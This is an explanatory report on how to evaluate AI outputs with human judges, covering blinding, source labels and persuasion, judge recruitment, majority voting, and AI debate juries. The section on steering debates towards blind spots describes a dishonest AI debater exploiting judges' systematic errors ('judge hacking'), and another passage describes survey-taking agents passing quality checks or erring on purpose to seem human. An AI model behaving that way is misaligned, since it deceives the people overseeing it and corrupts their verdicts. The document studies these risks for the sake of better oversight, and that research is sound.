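For a medical chatbot, a developer could ask clinicians to reject answers with dangerous errors and then let patients choose among the rest, so that each group judges what it can judge best. The groups could still disagree, for example if clinicians want a warning that patients find frightening or confusing. Whether to keep the warning depends partly on what patients do after reading it, which neither group's votes can measure.

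## Hiding the source of an output from its judges

Visitors to Arena vote before the site reveals which models wrote the answers, and the raters in *This House Debates AI* did not know which debaters were machines. The organisers hid the source so that judges would respond only to the text. Researchers can also hide other information to protect against different biases.

| Hidden from judges | Bias this prevents | Bias that can remain |
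|---|---|---|
| Whether a person or an AI wrote the text | Marking work up or down because a machine made it | A taste for the style typical of one or the other |
| Which company's model wrote it | Affiliation bias and the pull of a company's reputation | Liking or disliking AI in general |
| Which experimental condition it belongs to | Generous scoring of the condition that is supposed to work | Any bias about the author, if the text gives the author away |
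| What the study hopes to find | Answers meant to please the researchers | Loyalty and reputation, if names are visible |

Not every study can hide all four. A debate study can't hide the condition from its judges, because a judge who reads two opposing debaters knows the condition isn't consultancy. The researchers can still hide which protocol they expect to do better. If other people later score the judges' written explanations, the researchers can hide the condition from them.

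No form of blinding corrects an unrepresentative pool of judges. Nobody told the judges in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's writing contest which passages were AI-written, yet the trained writers and the lay judges favoured opposite sides. Blinding also doesn't remove the influence of judges' prior beliefs about the topic. A vaccine sceptic reading an anonymous argument for vaccination can still see what it argues for.

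### Blinded and unblinded assessors in clinical trials

Some of the best measurements of what blinding does come from medicine. A few clinical trials use two assessors for the same patients, one who knows which treatment each patient received and one who doesn't. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, combined 21 such trials with 4,391 patients. Most of the outcomes required judgment, such as whether a wound had healed. For each trial, the team calculated:

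ratio of odds ratios = odds ratio from unblinded assessors / odds ratio from blinded assessors

The odds ratio compares the odds of failure with the new treatment to the odds without it, so a lower number means a more successful treatment. A ratio of odds ratios below 1 means that unblinded assessors saw a larger benefit than blinded ones. The average was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), which is an exaggeration of 36%, with an interval from 4% to 57%.

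Unblinded assessors recorded 35% fewer failures than blinded assessors among treated patients and 18% fewer among the others. Equal leniency toward both groups would have distorted the comparison much less.

Blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on 78% of patients in the median trial, and changing the verdicts on about 3% of patients would typically have removed the bias. For example, in a trial with 100 treated and 100 untreated patients, a blinded assessor might count 45 failures among the treated and 50 among the untreated. If an unblinded assessor differs only in counting six of the treated failures as successes, the two agree on 97% of patients, but the treatment's apparent benefit rises from 5 percentage points to 11. Similarly, a company's graders could agree closely with outside graders and still be biased.

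Bias also appeared with other kinds of outcome. The 2013 review *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials* reports that unblinded assessors exaggerated the effect by 68% on rating scales (interval 14% to 230%). For outcomes that measure the time until an event, *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports a ratio of 0.73 (0.57 to 0.93).

Later reviews found smaller effects, and one found none:

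| Review | What it compared | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2012 | Two assessors within the same trial, 21 trials | 0.64 (0.43 to 0.96) |
| Moustgaard and colleagues, 2020 | Trials with and without blinded assessors, 397 trials | 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18) |
| Pitre and colleagues, 2023 | Assessors within the same trial, 83 trials | 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92) |
| Wang and colleagues, 2024 | Earlier studies of subjective outcomes, combined | 0.69 (0.51 to 0.93) |

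Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020), a team that included Hróbjartsson, were surprised by their null result. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* compared different trials within the same meta-analysis, and such trials differ in more than blinding. For example, trials run under everyday conditions may be less likely to blind their assessors and may also find smaller benefits, which would hide any exaggeration by unblinded assessors. Some "blinded" assessors may also have worked out who received the treatment. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms*, which also compared different trials, found no effect of blinding assessors on estimates of harm.

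Comparisons within a trial avoid this problem because both assessors see largely the same patients, though few trials are set up this way. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) describes the overall effect of blinding as modest. *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials* (Wang, Parpia and colleagues, 2024) concludes with high confidence that unblinded assessors exaggerate subjective outcomes. The reviews draw on overlapping evidence, so they don't independently confirm one another. Together, they suggest that knowing the treatment distorts judgments, but perhaps by less than 36%.

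Even a moderate bias could matter when people compare AI models. If a bias of 0.64 affected votes on two equally good models, the favoured one would win 1 / (1 + 0.64), or 61%, of the votes. That is a lead of about 78 points on Arena's scale, more than the 50 points between the models ranked first and fiftieth in May 2026. This is only an illustration, because a doctor assessing a wound and a visitor comparing two chatbots have different reasons to be biased.

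### Experiments that change only the label

Researchers can isolate the effect of knowing the source by giving everyone the same text and changing only what they are told about its author. In a 2023 study, Zhang and Gosline did this with advertisements and campaign messages by professional writers and GPT-4. Readers who didn't know the source rated the AI's work higher. Revealing the source narrowed the gap, mainly because readers rated human work higher when they knew a person had made it. Knowing that an AI was involved made little difference. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but the result shows why an experiment should label the human texts too, since labelling only the AI texts would have missed the bias.

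Labels had no clear effect on persuasion in an experiment with political messages. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written the message, some read that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The increase was 1.04 points smaller with the AI label than with the human label (95% confidence interval from 2.89 points smaller to 0.80 points larger), and almost the same with the AI label as with no label.

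The experiment rules out a large effect of labels but not a modest one, since an effect of 2.89 points would be 30% of the average shift. Most participants believed their label, so disbelief can't explain the result. The effect may also depend on who the participants are. Older participants responded an estimated 3.1 points less favourably to messages labelled as AI-written than to those labelled as human-written (p = 0.044). Gallegos and colleagues chose topics on which few people have firm views, and labels might matter more or less on other topics.

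People can be easier to persuade when they believe they are talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some participants believed they were talking to a chatbot, and others believed they were talking to another participant. A language model wrote all the replies and tried to talk each participant out of their initial position.

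People who thought they were arguing with an AI argued less and changed their minds more. They used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own side. Tomaino attributes this to people's beliefs about AI. In pilot studies, participants thought an AI was harder to persuade than a person, often because they thought its position was programmed in, so they saw little point in arguing with it. Arguing makes people think of more reasons for their own view, so those who argued less had fewer reasons to keep theirs.

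Three variations support this explanation. The AI's advantage shrank when participants were told that it could be persuaded, and again when they were given the goal of persuading it. The advantage disappeared when they received a one-way message they couldn't answer, though it should have persisted there if people just trusted AI more. Tomaino gives no effect sizes in this account, so it supports the direction of the effect but doesn't show how much the effect matters compared with, say, the choice of recipients.

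### Why labels affect some outcomes and not others

The one-way condition helps reconcile Tomaino's results with those of Gallegos and colleagues, whose participants read a message but could not reply, so a label could not reduce how much they argued. Gallegos and colleagues also described both the AI and the human author as experts, which gave readers little reason to trust one more than the other. They suggest that factual, evidence-based writing may be persuasive regardless of who readers think wrote it, and that more personal messages might be less persuasive with an AI label.

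This could also explain why Zhang and Gosline found an effect on perceived quality. Readers may give a person credit for skill or effort in an advertisement, while the evidence for a policy stays the same whoever presents it. But labels also did not significantly change how accurate the policy messages seemed, so the difference isn't simply one between ratings and attitudes.

Labels can also affect whether people are willing to listen. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes research by Lu, Tormala and Duhachek, who found that people were more open to hearing about opposing policy positions when an AI presented them. The researchers had expected this because people think AI has no bias or intention to persuade. The finding doesn't contradict the null result on policy support, since someone can be more willing to hear an argument and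 still reject it.

A study of conspiracy beliefs is harder to reconcile with Tomaino's. ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes a study of nearly 1,000 people in which conversations with an AI reduced confidence in conspiracies, whether participants thought they were talking to a person or a machine. Participants could have argued back in these conversations. Perhaps people's own arguments matter more on a question of taste, such as when to exercise, than on one where the other side can supply checkable facts. An experiment that used both kinds of topic with the same recipients could test this.

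### How judges recognise the source

Judges may still guess the source of an output when it isn't labelled. According to PsyPost's *Scientists demonstrate that AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality*, about three quarters of people in Salvi and colleagues' debates correctly identified GPT-4 as their opponent. People who believed they were debating an AI moved further towards their opponent's position. The researchers speculated, according to Reason, that losing to a machine hurts people's pride less. But these beliefs weren't randomly assigned, so some participants may have changed their minds first and then decided that such a persuasive opponent must be an AI.

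Wrong guesses about a text's source can also affect ratings. In an older experiment with automatically suggested chat replies, covered in PsyPost's *Study uncovers a surprising discrepancy* (2023), people rated partners they suspected of using the suggestions as less cooperative, even when the suspicion was false. Partners who did use the suggestions received better ratings. Ratings in an unlabelled comparison can therefore reflect the judge's suspicions as well as the text.

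Experienced users of language models are especially good at recognising AI writing. To find out how well regular ChatGPT users can spot machine-written prose, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked readers to label 300 non-fiction articles as human or AI-written and explain their decisions. The AI articles came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro. The majority vote of five frequent users was wrong about only one article. These users relied heavily on particular words but also noticed subtler features.

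A single reader may be less accurate than this. If five readers made independent mistakes and each was right 93% of the time, their majority vote would be wrong about once in 300 articles. Still, hiding the source does little to blind a judge who recognises it 93% of the time.

These readers were experts in using language models, but not necessarily in the subjects of the articles. A physician who never uses a chatbot might be less likely to recognise AI writing than a student who uses one every day. But as more professionals use AI at work, more of the people best qualified to judge its output will be able to recognise it. Newer models may write differently, so we can't infer from Russell and colleagues' result how easily judges would recognise current ones. Identifying which company's model wrote a text is a separate task, and the company's own staff probably have an advantage at it.

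Judges don't need to analyse style if something else reveals the source. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, for example, recipients could have guessed that they were talking to an AI because its replies were long and almost instant. Headings and bullet points may show that an answer came from a chatbot before anyone reads it. A judge who writes the prompts can also ask the model who made it.

Researchers often say little about how they prevented such leaks, even in fields where blinding is routine. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* found that 44 of 52 trials reported blinded assessors. The 44 included all 18 trials that relied on assessors' ratings, but five of those 18 didn't explain how they kept the assessors blind.

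### Measuring whether blinding worked

The simplest test is to ask judges what they think the source was, with "unsure" as an option. An index that Bang, Ni and Davis proposed for clinical trials in 2004 turns the answers into a number:

blinding index = share who guess correctly − share who guess wrongly

An index of 1 means everyone recognised the source, 0 is what random guessing would produce, and −1 means everyone guessed wrong. "Unsure" answers count in the total, so they pull the index towards 0.

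The unlabelled group in Gallegos and colleagues' experiment provides a real example. All the messages came from an AI, and 31% of participants thought so, while 39% thought a person had written them and 30% were unsure:

0.31 − 0.39 = −0.08

With about 530 people in the group, the margin of error is about 0.07. Participants therefore leaned slightly towards the wrong answer and showed no sign of recognising the AI. For Salvi and colleagues' debates with GPT-4, the index would be 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50 if everyone who failed to identify the AI thought it was human. For the majority vote of Russell and colleagues' five readers, the index is about 0.99.

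One index isn't enough when a study compares human and AI texts. Judges who call everything human would score −1 on the AI texts and 1 on the human ones without being able to tell them apart. Averaging the two gives 0, which correctly shows that they can't. In an invented example:

| Texts | Judges say AI | Judges say human | Unsure | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by AI | 55% | 25% | 20% | 0.30 |
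| Written by people | 35% | 45% | 20% | 0.10 |

The average is 0.20. Researchers can use it to estimate how much bias remains:

remaining bias = effect of a believed label × average blinding index

Suppose a separate experiment shows that people rate a text 10 points lower when they believe an AI wrote it than when they believe a person did. With an average index of 0.20, about 2 of those points would remain in the blinded comparison. This estimate assumes that a guess affects judges as much as a label does, and that unsure judges' ratings fall halfway between those produced by the two beliefs. A hesitant guess probably has less effect than a label, so the estimate may be too high.

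Asking judges to guess the source before they give a verdict draws their attention to it. If researchers ask afterwards, judges may base their guess on the verdict, for example by deciding that the better text must be human. Researchers could instead ask a separate sample from the same pool only to guess. That would show how recognisable the sources are without affecting any verdicts, but it costs extra and can't show which of the actual judges recognised the source.

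### Making the outputs look alike

If judges can recognise the source of an output, researchers can try to remove clues such as headings, bold type and bullet points. This is easy and usually does little harm when judges are assessing whether an answer is correct. But when they are assessing whether a report is easy to use, formatting is part of its quality, and removing it puts authors who used it well at a disadvantage.

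Matching length to hide the source can also change the result. When Hackenburg and colleagues held their AI to human speed and message length, it lost its lead over the coached debaters. A study that imposed those limits to blind its judges would have concluded that experts and AI were equally persuasive. Matching length lets a study compare how well each side uses the same space, but it excludes any advantage a side would have in practice from writing more.

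A longer answer isn't always better, because padding can impress judges without informing them, as Liu and colleagues' verbose debaters tried to do. Before matching answers for length, researchers should decide whether a longer one may win because it contains more content.

A third writer or another AI can also rewrite every text in the same style. This can work for factual answers if someone checks that the rewriting hasn't added or removed any facts. It can't work for creative writing, because judges would be comparing two pieces by the rewriter. Rewriting may also fail to hide the source. Russell and colleagues' experienced readers still identified AI articles accurately after the articles had been paraphrased or altered to seem more human. In Chakrabarty and Dhillon's contest, fine-tuning hid the AI passages from a detector much better, but it also changed which passages the writers preferred,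 so the experiment was then testing a different system.

Correcting the bias afterwards is not a safe substitute for hiding the source. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* warns that no statistical technique can reliably remove the bias once it has entered a study. A formula like the one above can show whether the bias is likely to be large, but the result depends on assumptions about how each judge reacts.

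When blinding is impossible, researchers can label texts at random, so that half of the human texts and half of the AI texts are labeled "AI" and the rest "human". They can then measure the effect of the text by comparing human and AI texts with the same label, and the effect of the label by comparing judgments of the same text under different labels. This method requires deceiving people and telling them the truth afterwards, and it works only if they believe the labels. In Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, 94.6% believed the true AI label and 89.3% the false human one, but experienced users of language models would probably be harder to fool.

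### When the audience would know the source

People usually know when they are using a chatbot. If knowing changes how they respond, a blinded study gives the wrong answer to some questions because its conditions rarely occur in ordinary use. Tomaino's results suggest that persuasion studies that hide the AI could underestimate how much an openly identified chatbot would change people's minds, at least when they can argue back. Hiding the source is still right for studying a covert influence campaign, whose targets wouldn't know the source either.

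The right comparison also depends on the decision it will inform. For a law requiring labels on AI-written messages, Gallegos and colleagues recommend comparing labelled messages with unlabelled ones, because human writing would normally carry no label. Comparing an "AI" label with a "human expert" label would not measure the effect of such a law.

Knowing the source can even improve a verdict. A lawyer who knows that a model tends to invent court cases will check its citations more carefully than a trusted colleague's, and hiding the source removes that reason for extra care. A study of how well lawyers supervise the model should therefore tell them when they are reviewing its work. A study comparing the quality of the model's briefs with a colleague's can hide the source, but the lawyers should then check every citation in both.

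A developer of a mental health chatbot might need both blinded and unblinded studies. Therapists could judge the accuracy and safety of its answers without knowing the source, while prospective users could decide whether to keep talking to it after learning that it is an AI. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* found that people can rate AI answers highly and still prefer to ask a human therapist, so high blinded ratings wouldn't show that people would use the chatbot.

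Running the same test with and without labels would show how much the source matters, but it can require many more judges. Gallegos and colleagues planned for 500 people per label to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference in persuasion. An evaluation with 16 expert judges is too small to reliably detect that difference, so its designers have to base their decision to hide or reveal the source on how people will use the result.

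## Recruiting judges and combining their verdicts

Published studies usually analyse fewer judges than they recruit. Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people through Prolific for their debate experiments and kept the verdicts of 507. The other 27% failed an attention check, finished suspiciously fast, or were randomly removed to balance the sample. These exclusions affect whose judgment the result describes, as do earlier decisions about whom to invite and how to pay them.

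### From invitation to analysis

The sampling frame is the set of people a study could have recruited. For Carro and colleagues, it was the Prolific users who passed their language and approval-rate filters. Only some of the people in a frame see an invitation, and fewer accept it. Velez and colleagues emailed their invitations, so they could report that fewer than one in a thousand were accepted. Researchers who advertise on a platform usually can't calculate that share.

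Screening can improve the verdicts while making the judges less typical. Rahman and colleagues kept about one in ten of the people they surveyed. A strict screen suits a study of what a protocol can achieve with careful judges. If a developer plans to use ordinary contractors, the study should select judges by the developer's rules.

Incentives affect how hard judges work and when they stop. Michael and colleagues took 0.05 off a judge's score for every extra round of debate. With this penalty, a judge who assigned the correct answer an 80% probability had to raise it to about 83% after another round just to keep the same score. Their accuracy figure therefore applies to judges who were penalized for continuing, and the same people might have done better without the penalty.

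Carro and colleagues paid judges for their time, at an average of £11.48 an hour for consultancy and £16.93 for debate. If higher pay makes judges read more carefully, some of debate's advantage could come from the pay. But average hourly pay also rises when people finish quickly, so the gap may have little to do with motivation. An identical bonus for correct answers in every condition would have made the protocols easier to compare.

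An attention check is a question that anyone who read the material could answer. In these experiments it came after the debate or consultancy, so the arguments could have affected who passed. Suppose each condition has 70 careful readers who are right 65% of the time and 30 skimmers who are right 50% of the time. Accuracy is 60.5% in both conditions. If all the skimmers fail the check after a long debate but none fail after a short consultancy, and judges who fail are excluded, the reported accuracy will be 65% for debate and 60.5% for consultancy. Researchers can avoid this by placing the check before the conditions diverge, or by also reporting the results with everyone included.

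Dropout can have the same effect without anyone deciding to exclude a judge. In the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, 2,566 of the 3,160 people assigned to a group completed the final survey. Users of the covertly persuasive chatbot were less willing to keep using it, so the people it irritated most may have been the most likely to drop out. Comparing dropout rates between groups would reveal any large difference, but equal rates wouldn't prove that the same kinds of people had left each group.

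Carro and colleagues randomly removed judges to even out the numbers with correct and mistaken beliefs. This doesn't bias the results within either group, but it wastes data and hides how common each belief was among the people recruited. Weighting the two groups equally would achieve the same balance while keeping everyone's answers. Researchers who prefer removal should make the random selection final before they see any verdicts, since otherwise they could redraw the sample until the result improved.

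### Chatbots and automated respondents

These steps assume that the judges are people. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, describes a software agent that completes surveys on its own and passes quality checks, and concludes that researchers can no longer assume "that a coherent response is a human response". Verasight's *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”* (2025) explains that AI agents answer substantive questions differently from people, so they could distort results and not just add noise. Verasight is a survey company, so it has a commercial interest in the problem and its solution.

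The main dispute is about how often software passes as a human respondent. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that Westwood and two follow-up articles overstate the case and treat distinct risks as one. *PNAS*, which published Westwood's article, rejected their reply, and they posted it themselves. They disclose that one of the five coauthors works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Prolific would lose business if researchers stopped trusting online samples, but that doesn't make the objection wrong. Research Live's *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution* similarly argues that Westwood showed what agents can do in a closed environment, and that good platforms can keep the risk low. Neither Rothschild and colleagues nor Research Live denies that software can pass as a respondent, so a study needs its own evidence that its judges were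 human.

A few automated judges can decide a close comparison. If 400 people split 52% to 48% between two models, one model leads by 16 votes. Seventeen automated votes for the other model, or 4% of the new total, would reverse the result.

In a persuasion study, automated recipients affect the measured shift differently depending on how they respond. If a tenth of recipients were programs that never changed their answers, a real shift of 12.9 points would be measured as 11.6. Programs that agreed with whatever they had just read would probably raise the figure.

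A real person who asks a chatbot for the answer is harder to exclude, because identity checks won't help. Carro and colleagues told participants not to use chatbots or any other outside source, and their results provide a partial check on whether people obeyed. Before any debate, the human judges chose the correct statement 48.5% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4 did so about 85% of the time when the researchers hadn't assigned it a belief. If a fifth of the people had copied from a model that accurate, the rest would have had to score about 39%. A score that low is possible, because the false statements were meant to be plausible, but widespread copying is unlikely.

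Other studies could include a few questions that current models answer easily and most people get wrong. Unusually good scores would then suggest that a judge is an AI agent, although an agent told to imitate an ordinary person might make mistakes on purpose. Recruiting through referrals or judging in person gives stronger protection, but both narrow the pool, so a study may have to choose between making sure its judges are human and recruiting typical ones.

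### Counting judgments and counting judges

Ten verdicts from one person contain less information than one verdict each from ten people. A judge who is careless, or who likes long answers, will probably be so every time. The effective sample size is the number of independent judgments that would give the same precision:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where n is the total number of judgments, m is the number per judge and r is the correlation between two judgments by the same judge. If 40 judges give 10 judgments each and r is 0.2, the effective sample size is 400 / 2.8, or about 143. For a result near 50%, the margin of error is then about 8 points, not the 5 points that 400 independent judgments would give.

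Asking the same 40 judges for more judgments soon adds little. With 20 judgments each, the effective sample size rises only from 143 to 167, and it can't exceed 40 / 0.2 = 200 however many they give. Recruiting 80 judges for 10 judgments each would raise it to 286.

Even a small correlation between a judge's verdicts matters when each judge gives many of them. Khan and colleagues collected 953 verdicts from 21 annotators, an average of 45 each. If verdicts from the same annotator had a correlation of 0.05, the 953 would carry about as much information as 296 independent verdicts. But this calculation is too pessimistic for some comparisons. If every judge sees both debate and consultancy, a generally careless judge will lower both scores, and much of the shared error will cancel out when the two are compared.

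The questions are a sample too, and the same formula applies with m as the number of judgments per question. Liu and colleagues had 369 judges but only four detective stories. If judgments on the same story had a correlation of just 0.05, their verdicts would estimate accuracy on detective stories in general about as precisely as 66 independent verdicts. Adding another thousand judges on the same four stories would barely improve that precision.

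A set of questions can also be unrepresentative in ways that no formula detects. Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements covering ten topics, including supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and images of black holes. In every topic, the true general statement is that scientists have achieved the development or are making progress on it, and the false one denies this. An honest debater could therefore point to a real achievement, such as Concorde. The results may not apply when the dishonest debater falsely claims a breakthrough, a lie that developers and investors may well have to judge.

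### Majority votes and shared errors

Several judges can vote on the same question. If three judges vote independently and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The first term is the probability that all three judges are right, and the second is the probability that exactly two are. At p = 60%, the majority is right 64.8% of the time. At p = 40%, it is right only 35.2% of the time, because voting strengthens whichever tendency the judges already have. With seven judges, the figures are 71.0% and 29.0%. The French mathematician Condorcet published the underlying theorem in 1785.

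Combining verdicts helps only if the judges make different mistakes. Three judges who always vote alike, perhaps because they all believe the same misleading quotation, are no better than one.

Majority voting can lower accuracy when most judges get some questions wrong. Suppose that judges are right 80% of the time on half the questions and 40% on the other half, for an average of 60%. Three judges voting together would be right on 89.6% of the easier questions and 35.2% of the harder ones, or 62.4% overall. A very large panel would be right on nearly all the easier questions and wrong on nearly all the harder ones, so its accuracy would be about 50%, worse than that of a single judge. Its verdicts on the harder questions would also look reliable, because a clear majority would support every mistake.

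### Steering debates towards blind spots

An AI debater trained to win has a reason to look for questions that fool most people. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) argues that this makes debate vulnerable whenever judges' errors are systematic. A dishonest debater can't target random mistakes, but if people reliably misread a certain kind of statistic, it can steer the argument until the verdict depends on one, a tactic researchers call judge hacking.

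Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, list biased and context-sensitive judgment as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI. Making judges more accurate on average wouldn't remove this bottleneck. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, explains that trained debaters can put different questions to judges from the ones people normally receive. Suppose that judges err on 1% of ordinary questions. If debaters learn to make 30% of their disputes depend on the kind of question judges get wrong, the judges will decide about 30% of disputes wrongly, even though they are still 99% accurate on ordinary questions.

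One debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. The post proposes a rule change that lets Bob overrule the human judge's answers on a small fraction of questions, set in advance at the share that people probably get wrong. If both debaters play perfectly, Alice can win only with an argument that survives errors in that share of the answers, so a dishonest Alice can no longer rely on one rare blind spot.

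But Bob can also use the rule against true statements. A commenter on the post points out that the answers relevant to one claim may be a tiny share of all possible questions, so Bob could overrule every one of them. It is also unclear how to choose the fraction when nobody knows the right answers. Someone in the discussion suggests raising it until debate stops making useful progress and then lowering it a little, which would set the fraction by how much debate can tolerate rather than by what is safe.

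Voudouris proposes juries as a partial remedy. A trick that works on one person may fail on two others with different training or habits of thought, so a debater would need an argument that fools a majority. Voudouris adds that a jury helps only if its members' errors are fairly uncorrelated, and that combining votes can amplify a bias the members share.

It isn't obvious which differences between jurors would help. Liu and colleagues sorted their judges by the main kind of evidence they had relied on, such as physical evidence or opportunity, and found that no group was protected from rhetorical manipulation. A jury whose members weigh evidence differently might therefore still be misled by the same rhetoric.

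Courts face a related problem. In the standard theory of collective verdicts, as *When consensus acquits* explains, judges' information is independent once the truth is fixed, so each extra vote to convict strengthens the case. This no longer holds if someone may have captured the whole panel. The paper's example is the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which by tradition acquitted a defendant whom every judge voted to convict. AI researchers needn't go that far, but a unanimous verdict on a question that normally divides people could be a reason to re-examine the debate.

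### Juries of people

Carro and colleagues provide the first substantial test of juries in AI debate. Each human judge first chose between two general statements about a topic, such as whether anyone had built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and then between two specific ones, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded exploratory research. The judge then went through three rounds of either debate or questions to a single adviser. Each person judged only one session, so repeated judgments by the same person don't inflate the sample.

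After the debate, some judges discussed it in groups of two to four, and others discussed it with two AI models assigned to opposite sides.

| Protocol | Sample | Correct at first | After the debate or consultancy | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% | |
| Debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| Debate, then a question on a related subtopic | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% | |
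| Debate, then discussion among people | 127 people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 105 people | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Majority vote after debate | 72 groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
| Confidence-weighted vote after debate | 72 groups of three | 45.8% | 65.3% | |

The gain from debate alone was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.028). Of the 92 judges, 19 switched to the right answer and 4 switched away from it. In consultancy, where judges heard from a single adviser, 16 of the 80 switched to the right answer and 18 switched away, yet average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

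The 16-point gain is probably larger than debate's real effect. Two other groups also read a debate and answered again before their discussions began, and they gained 11 and 4 points. The 324 people in all three groups went from 48.5% to 58.6%, a gain of about 10 points with a margin of error of about 5. This pooled result is stronger evidence that debate helps than the 16-point gain alone.

The researchers also suggest that the benefit carries over to related subtopics, but the evidence is weak. Accuracy on related questions was 58.4%, with a confidence interval from 49% to 67%, which includes chance.

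Carro and colleagues formed the voting groups afterwards from people who had read the same debate. In a confidence-weighted vote, each judge's vote counts in proportion to their stated confidence, so one judge at 90 can outvote two at 40. This method had the highest accuracy, but it was correct for only two more groups than the simple majority, 47 out of 72 against 45. The reported p-value (0.028 for both methods) is for the improvement from before the debate to after it, so it doesn't show that a vote is more accurate than a single judge.

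The advantage is about as large as the voting formula predicts. If independent judges are each right 58.6% of the time, majority votes in groups of three should be right 62.8% of the time, and the actual majority votes were right 62.5% of the time. The match is only rough evidence of independence, because the 72 groups include 216 of the 324 people.

Weighting verdicts by confidence can help only if confident judges are more often right. Here they were, with accuracy rising from 61% among all the judges in the researchers' analysis to 74% among those with confidence of at least 75. In the detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues, very confident judges did no better than the rest, so the same weights would probably have added nothing. AISI distinguishes between giving less weight to a judge's hesitant answers and giving less weight to judges whose confidence poorly predicts their accuracy.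 The second method requires some questions with known answers, but it would stop judges from gaining influence just by being overconfident.

The jury's composition made far more difference than the voting rule. With confidence weighting, groups in which most members began with the correct general belief were right 86.1% of the time after the debate, compared with 44.4% for groups with a mistaken majority. The average was 65.3% because the groups were split evenly between the two kinds. If 80% of the groups had begun with a mistaken majority, the average would have been about 53%, barely better than a coin toss. A developer would most need the jury to correct people in such a population.

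Discussion did not detectably improve accuracy. Among people who talked to one another, accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while confidence rose from 66 to 71. Discussion with the two AI models raised accuracy by about 3 points, which could easily be due to chance. One of the researchers coordinated the human discussions with prewritten neutral messages and ended each one after 3 to 10 minutes.

This is a disappointing answer to an open question on AISI's agenda. The agenda cites a 2018 study by Navajas and colleagues in which short discussions greatly improved a crowd's accuracy. The kind of task may explain the difference. In most research on crowds, people estimate quantities, so a guess that is too high can offset one that is too low. When there are only two possible answers, a group cannot settle on a middle position, and members can only persuade one another to switch.

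### Juries of AI models

Carro and colleagues also ran juries made up entirely of AI models. These results are not comparable with those from human juries, because the researchers told each model which general belief to hold. Many models followed the instruction closely, so a jury's accuracy depended heavily on how many of its members were assigned the false belief.

In juries of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, voting raised accuracy from 50.5% to 53.8%, a change that could be due to chance. Requiring the copies to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, a significant drop. Juries of seven were not reliably better than juries of three. The theory predicts these results when jurors share a model and most of them make the same mistake.

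Mixed juries, drawn from five models made by three companies, did better. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in mixed juries of seven (p = 0.006), while in juries of seven identical models it fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. The researchers warn that they can't attribute the benefit to using different models, because the members of the mixed juries also received different demographic personas, such as a religion and a political affiliation. Giving personas to copies of one model, and none to a mixed jury, would separate the two explanations. The researchers also didn't test voting in mixed juries.

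A jury made up of copies of one model can share the same bias. Without any assigned belief, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, was right 83.3% of the time when the true side's argument came first and 42.4% when it came second. Three copies reading the same transcript would share this weakness, and a debater that could arrange to go first would exploit it. Showing each order to half the jury would make the bias split the jurors instead of pushing them all toward the same side. The same precaution takes almost no effort with human judges.

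### What a study has to disclose

Readers can repeat a study, or adjust its results for a different population, only if they know how the researchers recruited and screened the judges. At a minimum, they need the recruitment source and filters, the judges' ties to the organisations involved, the exclusions in each condition, and the results for each group that might respond differently. They also need to know which decisions the researchers made before seeing the data.

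A preregistration is a public, dated plan that sets out the hypotheses, the sample size, the exclusion rules and the main analysis. Without one, researchers can try several reasonable analyses and report only the one that worked. If there is no real effect, ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of producing at least one significant result. Statistical corrections can account only for the tests that researchers report.

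The human experiments of Carro and colleagues meet some of these requirements:

| What readers need | What the paper provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The judge pool | Platform, language and approval filters, average pay | Judges' ages, countries and education |
| Ties | Funders, and credits for Anthropic's models received through a prize | Whether any judges worked for AI companies |
| Exclusions | Reasons and an approximate total | Numbers for each reason and condition |
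| Results by group | Accuracy and confidence by prior belief | Results for other groups of judges |
| A plan made in advance | A minimum sample size of 200, with the calculation behind it | Any mention of preregistration |

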